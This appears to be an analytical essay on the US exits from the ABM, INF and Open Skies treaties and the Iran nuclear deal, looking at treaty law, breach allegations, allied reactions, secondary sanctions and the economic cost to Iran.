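# US withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and arms control treaties as evidence against American credibility

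## What did the United States withdraw from, and what is credibility?

Between 2002 and 2020, the United States left four agreements that limited weapons or made military activity easier to monitor. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. In his first term, President Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Rival governments and American critics of the withdrawals cite them as reasons to doubt future American promises. The doubt most affects restraint pledges, which are a state's promises not to build, deploy or use a capability that it could have. Arms control consists largely of such pledges, and an international agreement to hold back the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need them too.

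### The four agreements

The ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack, and a nationwide shield on one side would have given the other a reason to build more missiles, so the treaty banned such shields. Each side could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each, according to the annotated text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. A later protocol cut the two sites to one. The parties also promised not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Russia took the Soviet Union's place after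 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed memoranda in 1997 that were meant to bind them to the treaty too. Washington therefore gave notice of withdrawal to all four governments in 2001, according to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty text, in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and banned them from having such missiles afterwards. The ban covered missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads, but not missiles on ships and aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), a briefing for Congress, the Soviet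 Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and both had finished by 1991.

The Open Skies Treaty required its members to let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their entire territory, so that each could see what the others' forces were doing. It did not limit weapons. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries, including Russia, signed it on 24 March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) counted 34 members and about 1,500 flights up to October 2019.

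Iran concluded the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power reactors and far below weapons grade, to hold no more than 300 kg of it, to run fewer centrifuges, and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several of the limits ran for ten or fifteen years. In exchange, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted sanctions connected with the nuclear programme. The American commitment was an economic restraint pledge, a promise to stop applying certain sanctions and not to reimpose them. Nobody signed the document, and the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment, a promise between governments that is not binding in international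 law.

| Agreement | Signed | Notice given | Exit took effect | President | Legal form | Official reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | George W. Bush | Treaty with Senate approval | Missile threats from terrorists and "rogue states", against which the treaty hindered defences |
| JCPOA | Concluded 14 July 2015, unsigned | No formal notice; announced 8 May 2018 | 8 May 2018; sanctions returned on 7 August and 5 November 2018 | Donald Trump | Political commitment | Limits on Iran expired too soon; the deal left out missiles and Iran's conduct in the region |
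| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Donald Trump | Treaty with Senate approval | Russian deployment of a banned cruise missile |
| Open Skies Treaty | 24 March 1992 | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Donald Trump | Treaty with Senate approval | Russian non-compliance |

The United States stayed in each of the three treaties for about three decades after signing it, but in the JCPOA for less than three years.

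The United States gave different kinds of reasons for these withdrawals. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, argued that the world had changed since 1972, that the Soviet Union, one of the two signatories, no longer existed, and that the main danger now came from elsewhere. He did not accuse Russia of any wrongdoing. Trump's main complaint about the JCPOA concerned its terms. For the two later withdrawals, his administration blamed Russian violations, which Russia denied. The reasons for leaving the INF Treaty were somewhat mixed, however. A fact sheet from the White House (2019) listed Russia's missile first but added that China and Iran, which the treaty did not bind, each had more than 1,000 missiles of the ranges it banned.

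### How a state lawfully leaves a treaty

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains the law on withdrawal, which comes mostly from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state is presumed to have no right to leave. It must then establish that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. Lawyers disagree about which treaties imply a right to withdraw. In a 1963 report to the UN's International Law Commission, Humphrey Waldock listed disarmament treaties among those that do not. The Convention left out his list, but the list shows why the negotiators of an arms treaty might prefer to include an exit clause.

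The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties all have withdrawal clauses. The ABM and INF clauses, both numbered Article XV, are nearly identical. A party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests", but it must give six months' notice and state what the events were. The Open Skies Treaty also requires six months' notice, given to a depositary (a government that keeps the treaty's records) and to every other member.

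The word "decides" lets the withdrawing state judge for itself whether events are "extraordinary" and its "supreme interests" are at stake, so the clause is less strict than those phrases suggest. Arms control agreements generally leave this judgment to the withdrawing state, though Helfer notes that they often require it to give reasons, which most exit clauses in other fields do not. The American note of December 2001, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to unnamed states and groups. The clause required a public explanation, but no court or commission had the job of checking whether the events were extraordinary enough.

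The notice period constrains a departing state more. Every obligation continues until the period ends, so the state cannot lawfully deploy a banned weapon right after announcing its exit. It also remains responsible after leaving for any breach it committed before the period ended. The other parties get time to prepare or bargain, and the departing state may revoke its notice before it takes effect. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The European Leadership Network's *ELN brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) quotes his announcement. The exit took effect six months later, as Jennings (2020) reported.

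Separately from withdrawal, treaty law allows a party to suspend its own obligations if the other commits a material breach, meaning a serious one. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a legal note, describes how the Trump administration used both routes on 2 February 2019. The State Department suspended American performance of the INF Treaty at once, citing Russia's material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV. Russia denied the accusation on which the suspension depended. The United States could withdraw based only on its own decision about its interests, although its notice cited the same Russian missile.

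When one party leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends for both, so the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty also freed Russia to build the missiles the treaty had banned. A treaty with many members normally continues without the one that left, as Open Skies did.

Exits of this kind are less rare than their publicity suggests. Helfer reports 1,546 denunciations and withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, though only 191 of those agreements, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member this way. The figures exclude two-party treaties and provide little information on security agreements in particular. They therefore show that leaving is an established legal practice, but give little indication of how normal it is for a great power to leave an arms treaty.

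The JCPOA has no exit clause, and because it is a political commitment, the Vienna Convention's default rules on withdrawal don't apply either, so the United States had no notice period or required wording to follow. The deal does allow a participant that thinks another is failing to perform to complain to a joint commission. If that fails, the participant can treat the unresolved issue as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. The United States left in May 2018 without going through this procedure. When Washington brought the sanctions back, it went against what it had said it would do. It broke a treaty obligation only if the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal made some part of it binding, which lawyers and governments dispute.

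### Withdrawal and cheating

Withdrawal, or exit, means ending one's own participation in an agreement, lawfully or not. Cheating means secretly violating an agreement while remaining a party to it. A state that cheats keeps benefiting from the other side's restraint after abandoning its own, and the other side may not find out for years, if ever. A state that withdraws announces the date, so its partners can adjust their plans from then on. Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that the two acts carry different risks of sanction and damage a state's reputation differently. He allows that quitting can be the ultimate act of disrespect for international rules, but he also sees a kind of respect for law in a state that follows the exit procedure when it could have cheated secretly.

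Vladimir Putin made roughly this distinction in 2001. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision*, Putin (2001) acknowledged that the treaty gave each party the right to leave, said that the step came as no surprise, and called it a mistake but not a breach.

The distinction between lawful withdrawal and violation offers little reassurance to a state that has made concessions it cannot quickly reverse. A state that has destroyed missiles under a treaty does not get them back when the other side gives six months' notice. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad under the JCPOA and could replace it only by enriching again. A government in that position cares whether the other side will still be complying in ten years, and a lawful exit ends compliance just as a violation does. The JCPOA exit is also hard to classify. Washington acted openly, which distinguishes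 the exit from cheating, but it did not use any exit procedure that the agreement provided.

### Credibility, reliability and resolve

Credibility is how far others believe that a state will do what it says. It includes both resolve, which is the state's willingness to carry out its threats even if it must fight or suffer losses, and reliability, which is whether it keeps its agreements. People who say that a president "damaged American credibility" often don't specify which they mean, and an act that hurts one can leave the other unchanged or even improve it.

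The US exit from the JCPOA shows that a government's threats to impose sanctions can be believed even when its promises to ease them are doubted. After May 2018 the United States threatened foreign companies with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned country even where no American is involved. Many large European firms believed the threat and left Iran, while Iranian leaders had new reason to doubt that Washington would honour any promise of sanctions relief.

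Unreliability can also make a state's threats less useful, even when others firmly believe them. Most demands on an adversary combine a threat to punish refusal with a promise not to punish compliance. Let *r* be the chance, in the adversary's eyes, that it will be punished if it refuses, and *q* the chance that it will be punished even if it complies. Refusing then adds *r* − *q* to its risk of punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, so refusing adds 80 percentage points. If the adversary stops trusting the promise and *q* rises to 0.7, refusing adds only 20 points, although the adversary believes the threat as firmly as before. A state that wants to win concessions by threat therefore needs both resolve, which raises *r*, and reliability, which keeps *q* low.

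The credibility of a pledge of restraint depends almost wholly on reliability. The recipient wants to know whether the United States will keep refraining from what the pledge forbids, even though it has the means and perhaps the motive to do it. The recipient has little reason to ask whether the United States is tough enough to carry out the pledge.

### What critics infer from the exits

Critics argue that the United States left these agreements when a president came to see them as a burden, and that a future president may leave the next one for the same reason. They conclude that a prudent rival should offer less in exchange for an American promise, or ask for more security up front. The argument does not require any of the withdrawals to have been illegal. If anything, the lawful ones support it better, since they show that the law does little to stop a president from leaving.

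The other side's conduct could weaken the inference that American commitments lack credibility. If Russia had already broken the INF and Open Skies treaties, as Washington maintains, those withdrawals show how the United States treats a partner that cheats, and a rival that intends to comply could expect better treatment.

A change of leader could also weaken this evidence. Trump made three of the four exits within about two years, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a president could give notice under the INF Treaty without congressional approval. The record may therefore reflect one man, or one party's view of arms control, more than the country. This is awkward for both sides of the argument, because a rival who accepts it must also expect presidents to keep changing during any long agreement.

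The last is a change in interests. Bush said that the ABM Treaty no longer suited the dangers the country faced. In *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, issued when the withdrawal took effect, Bush (2002) asked Congress for money to build the missile defenses the treaty had forbidden. If states leave agreements that no longer serve them, a rival will learn more about the next American promise from what the United States stands to gain by keeping it than from the promises it has dropped.

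## Had the other side broken the agreement first?

The United States defended its withdrawals from the INF and Open Skies treaties as responses to Russian violations. If that defence holds, the withdrawals may have protected arms control, because a state that can break a treaty while the other side keeps complying has little reason to keep its word. The defence requires a documented breach, and it is stronger if American allies agreed that the breach had happened and if Washington had first tried to end it by milder means than leaving. The four cases differ considerably on all three points.

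### Material breach and the remedies short of exit

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it, according to the text in Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969). It may instead keep complying while it presses the violator to stop.

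A single member of a treaty with more than two parties has fewer options, because the members other than the violator must all agree to end the treaty over a breach. A member that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any member may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". This rule suits disarmament treaties because one member's secret arsenal can endanger all the others.

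No court ruled on who had broken any of the four agreements, so the United States was judging disputes in which it was a party. Allied governments provided the closest thing to an independent judgment. They weren't neutral, but they had their own intelligence services, and Russian missiles of the kind covered by the INF Treaty threatened European countries far more directly than they threatened the United States.

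A government that wants to preserve a treaty can take its complaint to the treaty's commission, publish its evidence, bring in allies, sanction the firms that made the banned weapon, or build weapons that the treaty allows. These measures can take years to work. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet early-warning radar deep inside the country, where the ABM Treaty did not permit one. Moscow insisted that it tracked objects in space, although it looked exactly like other Soviet early-warning radars. After repeated American complaints, the Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, conceded a technical violation in 1989 and began to dismantle the radar in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because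 a missile that fits on a truck is much easier to hide and deny than a giant radar.

### The ABM Treaty: no breach alleged

By 2001 Washington had no such complaint. Its diplomatic note to Moscow, which the Arms Control Association reprinted, described the relationship with Russia as cooperative rather than adversarial. When Bush announced the withdrawal, he also pledged to cut the US arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. In the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), the president's press secretary agreed with Putin that the decision did not threaten Russia's security.

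Bush's remark that one of the signatories no longer existed hints at a different legal ground, a fundamental change of circumstances, which is hard to establish under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. The United States did not try to meet this standard and relied on the treaty's looser withdrawal clause.

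Critics replied that the treaty already allowed a limited defence. It permitted one site with up to 100 interceptors, and the threat Bush described was a handful of missiles from a small state. At the end of 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, less than half the treaty's ceiling, which suggests that the limit on numbers was not the obstacle.

But the argument has a weakness, because Bush wanted to defend the whole country, and the treaty banned a national defence of any size. Bill Clinton's administration had tried to negotiate an amendment to permit a limited national defence based in Alaska, but Russia had refused. Bush said that he had discussed with Putin, over many months, the need to move beyond the treaty. So the United States did try to negotiate before it left, but its aim was to escape a constraint, not to correct a violation. Knox (2001)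 reported for the news agency AFP that Bush went ahead despite opposition from Russia, China and key US allies.

### The INF Treaty: a breach that allies came to accept

The best evidence that the other side broke an agreement first comes from the INF Treaty case. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published in late 2018, Coats said that Russia had probably begun secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s.

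Russia allegedly exploited an exception in the treaty that let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base that missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which could pass for a permitted test of a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which could pass for a test of a permitted short-range weapon. By his account, the two sets of tests together gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

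The United States noticed Russian cruise missile tests in 2008 but did not publicly accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty until July 2014. It began to tell Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. Two senators asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the Senate debated it. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told Congress that analysts needed several tests before they knew that Russia was launching the missile from the ground.

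Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After Washington published its Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017, Moscow admitted that it existed but said that it had flown less than 480 km at its maximum range. The United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but did not publish the flight data, so outsiders had to trust American intelligence or the governments that Washington had briefed.

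Some evidence from outside the US government has since appeared. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a senior Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and a military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Reuters reviewed photographs of debris marked with the missile's designation, and Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, found the parts consistent with how he expected the 9M729 to look. The range figure comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have improved the missile after the treaty ended. Even so, a flight that long would fit the American account much better than the Russian one.

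Russia also accused the United States of violations, and the Congressional Research Service examined each accusation. Russia said that the target missiles in American defence tests, one of which flew about 1,000 km, were banned weapons. The United States answered that the treaty allowed old rocket stages to be used for research and that the targets had never carried warheads. Russia also said that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that drones are reusable aircraft because they return and land.

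The complaint about launchers was harder to dismiss. At its missile defence site in Romania, the United States installed a land-based version of the Mk-41, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Washington said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, and the treaty covered only launchers for ground-launched missiles. The Congressional Research Service found the American reading consistent with the text, but noted that Russia might be hard to convince because the treaty did not require the two versions to look different. It suggested that the United States might find it useful, for political reasons, to do more to reassure Moscow.

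America's allies came to support its finding in stages. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty and supported the American finding of material breach. NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) fully supported the American suspension and notice of withdrawal.

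US allies accepted that Russia had breached the INF Treaty more readily than they accepted a US withdrawal. *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that when Trump first announced his plan in October 2018, Germany's foreign minister warned of many negative consequences and Japan's chief cabinet secretary called a withdrawal undesirable. At the December meeting, allies led by Germany pressed Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*. Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply before the United States would suspend the treaty. The allies' unity in early 2019 was therefore partly due to a delay they had requested.

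The United States had tried remedies short of withdrawal. In 2016 and 2017 it called meetings of the treaty's Special Verification Commission, which had not met for sixteen years before that. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced a strategy of further diplomacy, research on new missiles within the treaty's limits, and economic measures against the makers of the 9M729. It promised to drop the research and the economic measures if Russia complied. Trump announced the withdrawal only ten months later, and Reif found it unclear which parts of the strategy the administration had carried out by then.

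At the last talks, in Geneva in January 2019, Russia offered, according to press reports, to demonstrate that the 9M729 could not reach the banned range if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary for arms control, argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. That is a sound objection to a static display, which is what Russia staged for foreign attachés a week later. But by refusing, Washington also passed up a chance to test Russia's most plausible counter-charge.

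The second motive was China, which the treaty did not bind. In The American Presidency Project's *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada* (2018), Trump said that Russia had violated the agreement for years, but also that the United States would have to develop the weapons unless both Russia and China agreed not to, so Russian compliance alone would not have been enough. John Bolton, his national security adviser, called the treaty outmoded and compared the decision to the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

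Supporters of new missiles in Asia argued that American air bases there were vulnerable and that the navy's ships already had too much to do. Opponents pointed out that the United States could reach Chinese targets from ships and aircraft without leaving the treaty.

Russia had much the same grievance about its own neighbours. In 2007 its former defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. The two governments backed a proposal to open the treaty to every country with such missiles, but no other country joined. Russia could then have withdrawn with six months' notice, but if the American finding is right, it stayed in the treaty and cheated instead.

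### The Open Skies Treaty: a breach that allies preferred to live with

The main US complaints about Open Skies concerned two small parts of Russian territory. In 2014 Russia limited observation flights over Kaliningrad, its exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km each. It said long zigzag flights had disrupted civil air traffic there. Russia also refused flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty bars observation flights within 10 km of a non-member's border, and Russia treats the two regions as independent countries. The United States and its allies regard them as part of Georgia, which is a member. In September 2019 Russia also refused part of a flight over a large military exercise.

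European governments broadly agreed that Russia was not applying the treaty properly. Stoltenberg said in May 2020 that Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia were inconsistent with it. France, Germany and several other European governments said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the American decision to withdraw. They thought the treaty still worked and was useful. Most of Russia remained open to their aircraft, and many members had no reconnaissance satellites to replace the flights.

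The United States could answer the restrictions proportionately, and had already begun to do so by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii. Members could also keep pressing Russia in the treaty's consultative commission. Leaving was a poor way to punish Russia in particular, because it ended American flights over Russia, but Russia could still fly over the European members, including the American bases there. The allies also lost the help of American aircraft and crews.

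Pompeo also complained that Russia appeared to use its flights to collect images for targeting infrastructure in the United States and Europe, but the treaty gave Russia that access. The restrictions near Kaliningrad and Georgia make a better case for a breach, though it is doubtful whether limits on such a small area defeated the purpose of a treaty that covered territory from Vancouver to Vladivostok.

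### The JCPOA: a partner that inspectors found compliant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported every quarter on Iran's nuclear commitments and, up to May 2018, found Iran within the main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded the 130-tonne limit on its stock of heavy water, which certain reactors use, and corrected the excess each time. The Trump administration itself certified Iranian compliance to Congress in April and July 2017. When Trump refused to certify the deal that October, his formal ground was that the sanctions relief was disproportionate to what Iran had given up. The day after he announced the US exit, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

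Trump's objections to the expiry dates, and to the omission of missiles and regional conduct, therefore concerned the terms of the agreement. These were serious criticisms, and the agreement's defenders conceded some of them, but a state doesn't breach an agreement by doing what the agreement doesn't prohibit. The JCPOA also left the United States free to impose sanctions over missiles and terrorism, which it was doing.

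Israel came closer to accusing Iran of cheating. On 30 April 2018, eight days before Trump's announcement, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents dealt mostly with a nuclear weapons project that Iran had ended in 2003. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003.

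The archive showed that Iran had carefully kept its weapons research while denying it had ever sought a bomb. After the American exit, the archive also helped lead inspectors to places where Iran had handled undeclared nuclear material. This damages Iran's claim to have been honest with the agency, but it doesn't establish that Iran was exceeding the JCPOA's limits on enrichment or centrifuges in May 2018. Britain, France and Germany did not treat it as a reason to leave, and they said on the day of the American exit that Iran was abiding by the deal's restrictions.

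From January 2018, American officials negotiated with the three European governments over the deal's expiry dates, inspections and missiles. Trump had threatened to leave the deal if they could not fix what he saw as its flaws. The talks sought new terms from Iran, but Iran did not take part in them. The United States bypassed the deal's dispute procedure, which would have required it to identify a commitment that Iran had failed to meet.

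| Agreement | Documented breach? | Did allies accept the finding? | Lesser remedies tried? | Grade as punishment of a violator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | None alleged | Nothing to accept; key allies opposed the exit | Talks on changing the treaty, not on compliance | Fails |
| INF Treaty | Yes, on strong though largely secret evidence | Yes, fully by December 2018 | Yes, for over five years, with some options left | Passes, weakened by the China motive |
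| Open Skies Treaty | Yes, but limited in area | Largely, though many thought it no reason to leave | Yes, including limits on Russian flights | Weak pass on breach, fail on proportion |
| JCPOA | No breach of the main nuclear limits at the time of exit | No | Talks with Europeans on new terms; dispute procedure unused | Fails |

### Does leaving punish the violator?

The best argument for leaving is that staying rewards cheating. A government that stays in whatever its partner does gives that partner no reason to comply. Coats believed that Russia aimed to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built and deployed a banned force. On that account, each further year of American compliance helped Moscow, and more meetings gave it more time. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, warned that an unanswered violation could undermine every other arms control agreement.

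Even if the other side cheated first, withdrawal frees the violator from its obligations too. Leaving punishes a violator only if it values the limits on its opponent more than its own freedom to build weapons openly, and there was reason to doubt that Russia did. Stephen Rademaker, a former US arms control official, told Congress that Russia so clearly wanted out of the treaty that it might welcome an American exit. He advised Washington to make Moscow alone bear the political consequences of ending it.

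The United States also had little ready to deploy. In March 2019 the Pentagon planned to have a new cruise missile ready about 18 months after its first test, and expected a ballistic missile to take at least five years. No ally had offered to host either. Russia already had several battalions of the 9M729 missile. After the treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, but Western governments did not believe it because they thought Russia had already deployed some. Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025, Reuters reported.

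Those who favoured a tougher response could point out that in the 1980s the Soviet Union agreed to give up its intermediate-range missiles only after the United States had begun to put its own in Europe. But that precedent supports building a threat and offering to trade it away, which the United States had begun to do under its December 2017 strategy without leaving the treaty. That strategy relied on the promise to stop if Russia complied. The Obama administration had weakened Russia's incentive to comply in 2015, when a Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, told Congress that the United States was committing to investments it would make whether or not Russia returned to compliance.

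Mixed motives do similar damage. Other states will learn from an exit that cheating can lose them a treaty only if they believe that compliance would have saved it. Pompeo's ultimatum and NATO's statement both said that Russia could still save the INF Treaty by destroying its missiles. But Trump's remarks about China, and Bolton's description of the treaty as outmoded, suggested that it was in danger anyway. Nine months before it gave notice under the INF Treaty, the same administration had announced its exit from the JCPOA while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A government that compared the two decisions had little reason to conclude that better Russian behaviour would have kept the United States in the INF Treaty.

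## What did the 2018 exit do to those who kept the Iran deal?

After the United States left the JCPOA in May 2018, every other participant, including Iran, stayed in. Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for another year, and Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU did not bring back the sanctions they had lifted. But Iran had accepted the limits so that it could sell oil, use foreign banks and attract investment. All of this depended on companies, and many of those large enough to make a difference also did business in the United States.

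### How secondary sanctions drive a firm out

Washington can forbid Americans to deal with Iran, but it cannot order a French or German firm to leave. It uses secondary sanctions instead, threatening to cut the firm off from the American economy if it stays.

The US Treasury's guidance on Trump's August 2018 executive order, which Iran Watch (2018) republished, lists three kinds of sanctions. Blocking sanctions freeze a firm's property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with the firm. Other sanctions restrict or close the accounts at American banks that foreign banks use to settle payments in dollars. "Menu-based" sanctions let officials choose from a list of penalties, such as refusing a firm American loans or export licences.

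The threat works largely through banks. A European manufacturer with no American customers may be unable to sell to Iran because its bank won't risk its dollar business by handling the payment. The manufacturer's insurer and shipping company face the same choice. Its government may want the trade to continue, but it cannot stop the US Treasury from penalizing the bank.

In July 2017 the French oil company Total signed a contract to develop phase 11 of South Pars, a huge gas field, with PetroChina as a partner. The gas was for Iranian consumers, and UN, EU and American rules all allowed the project then. Trump announced the exit in May 2018, and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave foreign firms two deadlines. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) allowed 90 days, until 6 August, to end dealings in gold, metals, cars, dollar banknotes and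 Iranian government debt. It allowed 180 days, until 4 November, for oil, shipping, insurance, central banking and the energy sector, which included Total's project.

During those months a firm could finish its work and leave. Afterwards it could still collect money for goods delivered before the deadline under a contract signed before 8 May, provided no American person or bank handled the payment. If it took on new business in the meantime, OFAC would consider that in deciding whether to punish it. State Department officials quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *President Announces Withdrawal from JCPOA and Reimposition of Nuclear-Based Sanctions on Iran* presented the delay as a way to let companies get their money out and avoid unintended harm to allies. OFAC (2018) confirmed on 5 November that once the delay ended, even an old contract offered no protection for new deliveries.

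In its May 2018 statement *US withdrawal from the JCPOA*, issued before the deadline, Total said it would leave the South Pars 11 project unless Washington granted the project a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of Total's financing, Americans held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States, but it had spent less than €40 million on South Pars 11. As an illustration, if Total had expected to make $1 billion from the field, a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion would have cancelled out that profit, even before considering its banks and shareholders.

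Total failed to get a US waiver. In August 2018, Iran's state news agency said that the Chinese state company CNPC had taken over Total's stake in an Iranian gas project, according to DW's *China's CNPC takes over Total's share in Iran gas project*. But in October 2019 Iran's oil minister announced that CNPC had left too. bne IntelliNews' *Total set to abandon Iran deal unless US waiver is granted* reported that the German insurer Allianz and the Danish shipping company Maersk Tankers had also begun to wind down their Iranian business in May 2018, and that Siemens had ruled out new orders.

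Many companies had been reluctant to enter Iran even while the United States was in the deal. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, attribute this to the remaining American sanctions, fears of money laundering, and Iran's fragile banks. O’Sullivan (2025), in *The U.S. Abandonment of the JCPOA*, a paper in a student journal at Tufts University, adds that Trump's early threats to leave also deterred companies.

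A promise of sanctions relief has to convince investors as well as the government that receives it. An investor who sees a 10 per cent chance each year that sanctions will return gives a ten-year project only about a 35 per cent chance of finishing before they do. Iran could lose much of the deal's benefit just because companies expected an American exit.

### The cost to Iran

Iran's oil exports fell before the US oil sanctions took effect. They peaked at about 2.7 million barrels a day in June 2018 and were down to 1.9 million by September, according to the US Energy Information Administration. In November the Trump administration let eight countries keep buying Iranian oil for 180 days if they continued to reduce their purchases. On 22 April 2019 it announced that it would not renew these exceptions when they expired on 2 May, and said it wanted Iran's exports as close to zero as possible,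 according to Katzman (2019), a Congressional Research Service report.

Iran exported an estimated average of more than 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2017 and less than 0.4 million in 2020, according to Peterson and Dunn's analysis for the EIA, *Iran's crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020* (2021). Exports fell by about 84 per cent, partly because of the pandemic. More than half of the remaining exports went to China, much of the oil relabelled as coming from countries such as Malaysia or Oman.

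Iran does not publish its oil export volumes, and participants in the trade try to hide it, so the available figures are estimates. For the last three months of 2020, the United States Institute of Peace found estimates ranging from 300,000 to 900,000 barrels a day.

The rial lost more than half its value on the unofficial market, and annual inflation rose from about 10 per cent in mid-2018 to about 52 per cent in April 2019, according to World Bank figures in bne IntelliNews' *US sanctions to drive Iranian GDP to 4.5% contraction in 2019*. The economy shrank by 6 per cent in 2018 and 6.8 per cent in 2019, by later World Bank estimates in the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune. Oil accounted for most of the decline. *Iran's Economic Update* (World Bank, 2020) reports that output for April to December 2019 was 7.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, with the oil sector down 37 per cent and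 the rest of the economy almost flat.

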